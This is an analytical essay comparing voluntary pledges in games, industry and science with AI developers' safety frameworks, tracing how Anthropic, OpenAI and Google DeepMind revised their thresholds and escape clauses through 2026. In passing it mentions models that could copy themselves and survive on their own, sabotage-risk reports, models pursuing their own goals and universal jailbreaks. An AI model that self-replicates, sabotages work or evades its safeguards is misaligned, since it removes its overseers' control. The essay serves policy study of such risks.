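Contestants played for much larger sums on *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. They could talk first and promise whatever they liked. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler studied 574 finalists in *Split or Steal?* (2012). The average jackpot was £13,416, the median £4,300 and the largest £100,150.

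About 53 per cent of the contestants split. Roughly the same share had explicitly promised to, and those who had promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split, after controlling for age, sex, jackpot size and other factors. No other fact about a contestant predicted the choice so well. Van den Assem and colleagues do not claim that the promise caused the cooperation, since a contestant who already meant to split had good reason to promise it. They also mention a study of a similar Dutch show, in which promises went with cooperation when contestants volunteered them but not when the host had asked for them. Companies signed the Seoul commitments at the invitation of two governments, so their signatures may be weaker evidence of their intentions than unprompted promises would be.

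With jackpots of up to £500, 73 per cent of contestants split. The rate fell to about 45 per cent as the jackpot grew, with no clear further decline above about £1,500. The researchers call this the "big peanuts" effect, because several hundred pounds would be a large stake in a laboratory but looked trivial on a show where people sometimes played for tens of thousands. A company may judge its losses in the same relative way. Withholding a minor model while it sells several better ones may seem a trivial loss, but withholding its flagship will not, whatever the sums are.

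Contestants split no more often, and if anything slightly less often, with opponents who had promised to split. In the first round, 41 per cent of the eventual finalists misrepresented the hidden amounts they held. Everybody found out soon afterwards, but this made no measurable difference to how opponents treated them in the final. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that players saw lying as part of the game, as people do in poker. Alder's loss of reputation would likewise shrink if the public came to see rewritten frameworks as normal business.

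Nobody on the show could dispute what had happened, because each contestant opened a ball with the word "split" or "steal" inside, in front of a studio audience. A developer with a vague threshold can publish a model and claim to have kept its promise. The show's figures therefore probably overstate how often promises with vague thresholds would be kept, although the comparison is rough. Contestants were also strangers who would never play each other again, while companies must keep dealing with the same governments and customers.

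### When nobody knows where the line is

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a disaster. Groups mostly succeeded when they knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how bad the disaster would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

The follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), tested how much uncertainty it takes to undermine cooperation. At the University of Magdeburg, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each received €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips for the group, with ten chips available at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold,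 each member lost €15. With the threshold at 150 chips, each member would end with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, but only €16 if nobody bought any.

Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only that a computerised wheel would pick it at the end from a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely.

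The width of the range changes what one player gains by cheating a little. Suppose that the others are buying enough to make the group completely safe, and one player considers dropping a single dear chip. That saves 95 cents, which is the price less the 5 cents that the chip pays back. If the threshold is exactly 150, dropping the chip brings on the disaster and costs €15. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the missing chip adds 10 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of €1.50, and the player should still buy it. Between 140 and 160 it adds only 5 points, or 75 cents, and cheating pays. In general, full cooperation can sustain itself only if

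Q_max − Q_min ≤ X / (c_B − b).

The left side is the width of the range. X is each player's loss in a disaster, c_B is the price of an expensive chip, and b is the return on that chip. Here the limit is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

| Where the threshold lies | Expected loss from dropping one dear chip | Groups that avoided the disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
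| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None, though one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

The students' behaviour and pledges were much as the formula predicts. In questionnaires afterwards, players with a known or nearly known threshold mostly said they had pledged what they intended to buy. Under the same rules, players facing the wider ranges said they had pledged mainly to get others to buy.

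These results bear on the case for agreeing early on a danger line. Companies may all sincerely agree that some level of capability is too dangerous to publish. But if nobody knows whether the danger starts at this model or three models later, each release adds only a little to the expected harm and brings in its full revenue. The students knew the limits of the range and the odds within it, which is more than developers know about dangerous capabilities. The formula also implies that the problem is worse for a company that would bear only part of the damage. A player who stood to lose €7.50 instead of €15 would need a range narrower than about 8 chips.

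A written threshold such as Alder's doubling may help by giving everybody a definite number to watch, but it does not solve this. Nothing terrible happens at exactly twice the success rate, so the threshold deters a company only if somebody punishes it for passing that number. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate. They argue that when a tipping point is too uncertain for fear of it to deter countries, those countries need to create their own deterrent, and they cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

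In the game, chips add up, so nine careful players can partly make up for a careless tenth, but careful developers can't make up for a careless one if a single published model is enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, a company that believes all its rivals are withholding knows that its own release would be decisive, which gives it a stronger reason to hold back than any student had. A company that expects one rival to publish has hardly any reason to hold back. Karnofsky's worry about developers outside the agreement is therefore more serious for weights than for emissions.

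Better tests might narrow the range of possible danger thresholds as models approach it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tried a similar narrowing with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. A group that finished below the threshold lost 90 per cent of its members' remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, without notice, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had shrunk to either $84–156 or $108–132.

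| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109.40 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124.20 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The difference between 70 and 30 per cent was not statistically significant, since there were only ten groups of each kind. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten contributed $132, the amount needed to be safe wherever the threshold lay. A late improvement in testing could therefore rescue a weak agreement, but it has to be large, and companies may still do less than safety requires.

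Hurlstone and colleagues also review earlier experiments that offer some support for early thresholds. An uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold. In another game, a mandatory halfway target modestly increased groups' chance of meeting the final one, which is some evidence for the intermediate steps that Alder could add to its rule. In a game where players began with unequal means, being able to exchange pledges greatly improved the odds of success, because richer players could signal that they would do more. All players knew the threshold in these last two games.

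### Companies that made pledges

Companies have made voluntary promises about pollution for decades, with money at stake. The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and the environment. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces the programme to the industry's poor public image, and Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes mainly in industries seen as unsafe or untrustworthy. AI companies were in a comparable position in 2023, when public concern about their products was rising and governments were considering laws.

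The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without penalties for members that ignored it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic-release figures that American factories must report by law. They found no evidence that joining made a company clean up faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox blamed opportunism, since a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its commitments. They concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit sanctions.

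This is close to the Alder example, in which a company that plans to escape its promise has more reason to sign than an honest one. An observer could learn little from a company's membership of Responsible Care, and might even be misled by it. But the programme did not necessarily make anybody pollute more. Companies with the worst reputations had the most to gain by joining, and they may have been slow to improve for reasons unrelated to the programme. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper, the Chronicle, that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

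In the same article an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included checks by third parties. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme live up to its promise. He thought that successful programmes usually relied on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outsiders to check compliance. A weak pledge can become stronger, but in this case it took more than ten years and followed published evidence that the first version had not worked.

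Emissions targets are a better match for if-then commitments in one respect, because companies set them years before they fall due. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets fell due in 2020. About 60 per cent met their targets, about 9 per cent missed them, and the other 31 per cent stopped reporting on them before the outcomes were known.

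For every company that admitted missing its target, more than three went quiet. If all the quiet ones had missed, the failure rate would be about 40 per cent rather than 9. Some probably met their targets, or changed them after a merger, but companies seldom keep quiet about success. The reported successes also call for some caution, because companies choose their own targets and can choose easy ones, and the pandemic cut many businesses' energy use in the year these targets fell due.

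Jiang, Kim and Lu also looked for consequences. When companies announced the targets, their press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose. When companies missed them, the researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, press coverage, ratings or shareholders' proposals. Critics of easy promises fear this pattern, in which companies are rewarded for making a promise and not penalised for failing to keep it. It also supports the sceptics' prediction that open breaches will be rare, since a company can usually let a promise lapse without announcing anything. However, most of these companies reported doing what they had promised despite the apparent lack of a penalty, which counts against the sceptics.

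### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria might acquire new resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from cancer-causing viruses out of the laboratory, but acknowledged that no harm had been shown. Researchers held off until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to its likely danger, while the riskiest experiments would wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

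By Berg's later account, scientists around the world observed the pause. He was its chief organiser, so his account is not independent, but the field was small enough that a breach would have been hard to hide. Several things made the promise easy to keep. The people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments, and they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique the year before. Few laboratories could do the work, and those that could depended on one another for materials and on public agencies for money. The pause also had an end in sight, so nobody was giving up more than some months' lead. Hardly any business depended on the technique yet, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit it, until 1976.

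In 1977, when several teams were racing to copy the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. They had breached the later guidelines, not the 1974 pause, but the breach came soon after the potential rewards in the field had grown.

The scientists of 1974 also dealt with an uncertain danger in a way that few AI developers have copied. They listed kinds of experiment instead of trying to measure how much risk was too much, and any biologist could tell whether a given experiment was on the list. Alder's doubling, by contrast, depends on a trial whose result is open to dispute. A rule covering any model trained on certain biological data would be much cruder, catching some harmless models and missing some dangerous ones, but an engineer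 could say in advance whether it applied.

### Who can check, and how soon

Two of these cases are laboratory games played for small sums, and even the largest jackpot on *Golden Balls* was tiny beside the revenue from a leading AI model. Contestants cooperated less as stakes rose, but the rate levelled off long before £100,000. These results don't show whether it would stay level at £1 billion. People in the games also promised and acted within the hour, knowing exactly how much money keeping their word would cost. None of them made a promise they would probably never have to keep, then learned years later that they had to. Of the evidence here, only the emissions targets come close to testing that situation, and they differ in having fixed dates, so they always fall due.

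Outsiders could check Responsible Care because the law already made factories report their toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Jiang, Kim and Lu had to rely on what companies chose to disclose, and could not track nearly a third of them. A promise to withhold weights is easy to check once a company publishes a model, because everybody knows the same day and independent researchers can download the model and test it. They can't do that before publication, when the company's own results are usually the best evidence of whether the model has crossed the danger threshold.

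A published model also can't be recalled, even if researchers show within weeks that it was over its developer's threshold. A chemical company that broke its promise could pollute for years before a researcher noticed, but it could then stop, as could a company that missed an emissions target. Public anger or a better audit could still change how an AI developer handles its next model, which is roughly how Responsible Care improved.

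## How developers have rewritten their frameworks

AI developers revise their promises much more often than the chemical industry, which took more than ten years to tighten Responsible Care. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its first framework after sixteen months, and Google DeepMind produced three versions between May 2024 and September 2025.

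A revision is stricter if the company must do more or act sooner, and looser if it can do less or act later. A revision can also clarify a promise by settling what its words mean. Companies often call their changes clarifications, and some are, but a revision that resolves an ambiguity in the company's favour also loosens the promise.

All three companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, so their frameworks mostly deal with training, hosted access and theft. Their revisions still matter to developers that publish weights. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might follow it in weakening them.

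### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, but promised to define each new level's tests by the time it built models at the level below. It also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its safeguards.

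Anthropic's rules required it to test its models whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, or after three months of improvements to a trained model. The tests also had to leave a sixfold safety margin below the next level.

In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted four lapses during its policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It finished a round of tests three days late. It replaced the tasks specified for its autonomy tests with ones it considered better, without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin.

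Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. Version 2.0, published the same day, doubled the interval from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. A sceptic could say that Anthropic broke its rules in small ways and then relaxed them. But Anthropic reported a three-day delay that no outsider could have detected, and rushing a test may well be worse than running it late.

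Anthropic listed eleven notable changes in version 2.0. Three made the policy stricter: a new threshold for models that speed up AI research, written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and more internal and outside scrutiny. One made it clearer, by using "ASL" only for sets of safeguards. Six loosened it:

- the longer testing interval
- general requirements in place of fixed numbers for how to test
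- general goals in place of a detailed list of ASL-3 controls
- lighter safeguards for internal use and trusted customers
- a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, in place of a threshold that triggered stronger safeguards, for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own
- no more duty under ASL-2 to protect models against distillation and other large-scale attacks.

Anthropic listed the last of these under the heading of clarified security rules.

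The remaining change is harder to classify. Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance, whereas version 2.0 required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but the company also judges whether its case is good enough and no longer has a fixed test to fail. In 2024 Karnofsky proposed attaching the hardest practical test to each threshold, so Anthropic moved away from his proposal on this point.

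Anthropic also widened its escape clause in version 2.0 but didn't include this in its list of notable changes. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. From version 2.0, a rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards could be enough.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance from version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said that its thresholds didn't fall into neat levels and that the promise added "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also described some of the dangers beyond ASL-3, by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and splitting the one for AI research in two. About seven weeks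 later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time. Under the old promise, it would have had to define tests for ASL-4 by then.

Anthropic disclosed the dropped promise in the changelog at the back of the policy. In the summary on its updates page, it mentions only the new commitment to reconsider thresholds and calls the changes "minor updates". The promise had mattered to people outside the company, and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic employee who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*, had cited it when he argued that the policy could force a pause.

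Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the protection against theft of weights. Previously, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic now exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later it released its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic described this as a minor change to a footnote. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument works if a thief keeps the weights, but a thief who posted them online would give everybody a model without safeguards, the same danger that makes it hard to justify releasing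 such a model's weights openly.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, has since said that people there disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was supposed to stop skilled employees with authorised access. He thought this was unrealistic in the time available. The revision therefore settled a real disagreement, but in the way that was easier for Anthropic and just before it had to comply.

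### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped that language from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote about the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

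Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. For models that could help expert teams make worse weapons, it promised protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use. Security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing weights, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, became a recommendation to the industry.

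The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A and depend on competitors. They cover only "highly capable" models, then defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. It also promised to make a significant effort to adopt any competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

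If Anthropic builds a highly capable model and a rival that takes few precautions is a few weeks behind, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. Sceptics had this kind of race in mind when they predicted that promises would fail. Anthropic also decides whether each condition holds, and conceded that it often wouldn't have enough information to be sure.

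Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy contained only the higher threshold for highly capable models.

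This looks like the revision a sceptic would predict, since it came after internal tests had raised the chance of a trigger. However, Anthropic was already doing much of what the abandoned threshold would have required. It had promised to report on the sabotage risk of each model clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of that decision.

Some of the other changes were stricter. Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any more dangerous ones it used internally. If it justified going ahead mainly by pointing to risks already posed by other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, would both have to approve. An outside reviewer would have to examine any report that covered a highly capable model and omitted important information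 from its public version. Anthropic also began a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it said were not "hard commitments".

Version 3.0 was probably slightly stricter about withholding weights. ASL-3 protections include filters that run on Anthropic's own machines, so Anthropic couldn't keep its promise to maintain them if it published the weights of a model that needed them. It now makes that promise whatever its rivals do, whereas the escape clause in version 2.0 covered every safeguard. Anthropic had no plans to publish such weights, so it would lose little by keeping the promise.

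### Four amendments in four months

Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that two of the amendments dealt with the threshold for automated AI research.

The original wording could have meant that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or only that researchers were getting twice as much done. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is a harder standard to meet because doubling research output may not double progress. In its later example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year brings two normal years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

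In version 3.4, Anthropic specified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. AI has doubled the pace in that case, but the overall trend is not accelerating. Anthropic does count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

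Anthropic called the April change mostly a clarification. Both changes resolved an ambiguity in favour of a higher threshold. In November 2026 METR, which had begun assessing the company from outside, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Whether that comes near the threshold depends on the baseline for measuring the pace, which Anthropic had revised in July. Also in November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock-market debut.

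In version 3.3 of its framework, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Before, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the model must also be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, which makes it harder to cross. Anthropic also fixed the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by rivals can't make a new model look less dangerous.

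The other amendments concerned oversight. Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to say publicly when it had removed material from a report. It also let Anthropic show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. This weakened an internal check, because version 3.0 had relied on employees to object if Anthropic left something important out of the public report, though 200 people can still object.

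### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI scored each model low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could not release a model if any score after safeguards was above medium, or continue developing it if any was above high.

OpenAI's April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels. A model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. These rules are simpler, but "sufficiently" leaves more to judgement than the earlier score did. OpenAI also began tracking AI self-improvement and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it would handle persuasion through its other policies.

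In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Its 2025 framework keeps this kind of test only for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. This loosens the requirement for hosted models but keeps the stronger test where attackers would have the most freedom.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

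These are the most demanding conditions any of the three companies attached to an escape clause, but they are much easier to meet when the rival has published its weights. A published model has almost no lasting safeguards, so nearly any that OpenAI applied would be stronger. If the rival's model is as dangerous as OpenAI's, OpenAI can also argue that its own adds little to the overall risk. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline stops a rival's release from lowering a model's rating, but under this clause the release can still weaken the safeguards that the rating requires.

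OpenAI made these changes two months after warning that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It first treated a model as High in biology three months after the changes.

### Google DeepMind's three versions

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The company described it as exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025.

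The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, in February 2025, was more specific. It recommended a level of security against weight theft for each threshold and set out a procedure for deciding whether a model's safeguards were good enough to deploy it. But Google DeepMind also wrote that some of the precautions were recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little good unless other developers took them too. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and received far more criticism, partly because it had started from a firmer promise.

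The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews to large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Both changes made the framework stricter, but the same version contains the clause described earlier that lets Google DeepMind weigh the benefits of publishing weights against the risks. Google is more likely than Anthropic to use such a clause because it publishes the weights of a family of smaller models, called Gemma.

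### What each escape clause demands

Written escape clauses differ in what triggers them and in how much the company has to admit or do when it uses them.

| Text | When the company may relax | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
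| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | A rival has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic's added risk is small | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, second version (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | No particular steps |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | It has confirmed that a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
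| Anthropic 3.0 onwards (2026) | Its promises to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or every close rival is careful | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, with approval from the board and trust if rivals' risks are a major part of the argument |

According to Williams and Freund, the second version of Anthropic's framework started from strong safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals were careless. The third version starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Both rules could lead to the same safeguards in a race with careless rivals, but only the old one would have required Anthropic to announce that it was lowering its standards.

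None of these clauses requires a company to admit that its work is "no longer safe", as METR's suggested version does. Anthropic's second version came closest, because it required the company to acknowledge that AI, including its own, posed a serious risk.

### The dispute over version 3.0

In the post announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reviewed how its original policy had worked. It had hoped that the original policy would push its own staff to build safeguards, that other companies would copy it, and that each threshold would serve as an alarm for governments.

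The first two hopes had partly come true. Anthropic credited the policy with making it develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union had also begun to require developers to publish frameworks.

The alarm had not worked because, Anthropic found, its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic helped with also gave ambiguous results, partly because newer models came out before it finished. In 2024, Karnofsky had foreseen this problem with easy tests.

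Anthropic added that US politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that a single company could not meet the highest security standards. RAND had called its top security level, meant to stop the most capable governments, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy, so it openly revised its promise instead of reinterpreting it.

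Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a neutral witness, but parts of his defence are unflattering to the company. He said declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, because the policy would then have required it to slow down or stop unilaterally. He felt this put enormous pressure on the company to conclude that its models fell short of the thresholds. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

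Karnofsky's account is first-hand support for the sceptics' main argument, since, as he tells it, the temptation that Alder faced in the worked example existed inside the first company to publish such a framework. The sceptics wanted outsiders to make the judgements or impose penalties, but Karnofsky proposed reducing what a company loses by admitting that its model is dangerous, so that it can assess the danger honestly.

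Karnofsky also said that he had always expected the early policies to change, and that nobody should treat a looser revision as dishonourable in itself. He had hoped the policies would create urgency inside companies and give regulators something to copy. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core aim, and he thought it a mistake for careful companies to slow down while others didn't. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

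Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in the AI-safety community, objected that Anthropic employees had gone well beyond giving an impression. He recalled more than a dozen conversations in which they told him the policy "binds them to a mast". Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. He also pointed to an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

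Habryka replied that a company that can change its promise at any time has not committed to anything. He didn't want Anthropic to keep the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but he thought the company should answer for having made the promise. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of who had promised what to whom.

The texts help explain why both men could think their account was right. The clause Karnofsky suggested in his 2024 primer already made a company's promises depend on its rivals, which is consistent with what he said in 2026. But Anthropic's version 1.0 contained only the emergency clause, and a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that Anthropic would pause even if ordinary competitors did not. Staff who called the policy binding were describing that text fairly accurately, except that Anthropic had the right to amend it.

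In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He still preferred an open retreat to breaking the promise silently later or changing the policy just before a release. He saw the new policy as very different from the old escape clause, which applied only if another company reached a threshold first and Anthropic's extra risk was small. Under the new policy, Anthropic could be the first to reach it. He wrote that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and expected that pointing at competitors would become an excuse for almost anything.

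Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but became more positive about it. They feared that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since announcing a high risk in a report would attract far less attention than breaking a promise. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they thought using the old escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. On balance they preferred honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They criticised Anthropic for leaving out easy unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and for still largely evaluating itself.

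Habryka, Mowshowitz and the two GovAI researchers all accepted that Anthropic was unlikely to pause on its own just because the policy said so, though they disagreed about how much blame it deserved and whether the new policy would do any good. The episode is strong evidence against relying on a voluntary promise to pause, since even people who had hoped for more from the policy did not argue that Anthropic should simply keep its word.

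By late 2026 there was some evidence on how the new approach was working. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the results of its public bounties from April to September. This supports Karnofsky's belief that ambitious but achievable goals can motivate a company without any threat to stop development. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

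Criticism continued in October, when Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's actions that made him question what kind of company it was, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing decisions that had some downside for the company, including supporting California's AI law and delaying the release of a model called Mythos.

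Then, in November, Anthropic slowed down although nothing in its published promises clearly required it to. It postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of AI's risks depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Reuters noted that he recommended a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

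Mowshowitz had promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. Whether six weeks counts as extended is debatable. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise. It also shows the weakness of relying on goodwill, because Anthropic chose how long to wait and can shorten the wait at any time.

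### Direction and timing

Supporters of early promises were mostly right to expect more outside checks and reporting. Anthropic strengthened both even as it weakened other parts of its policy. Some thresholds became more exact, including Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for new weapons, but developers usually weakened the promised response to crossing them or made it depend more on what rivals do.

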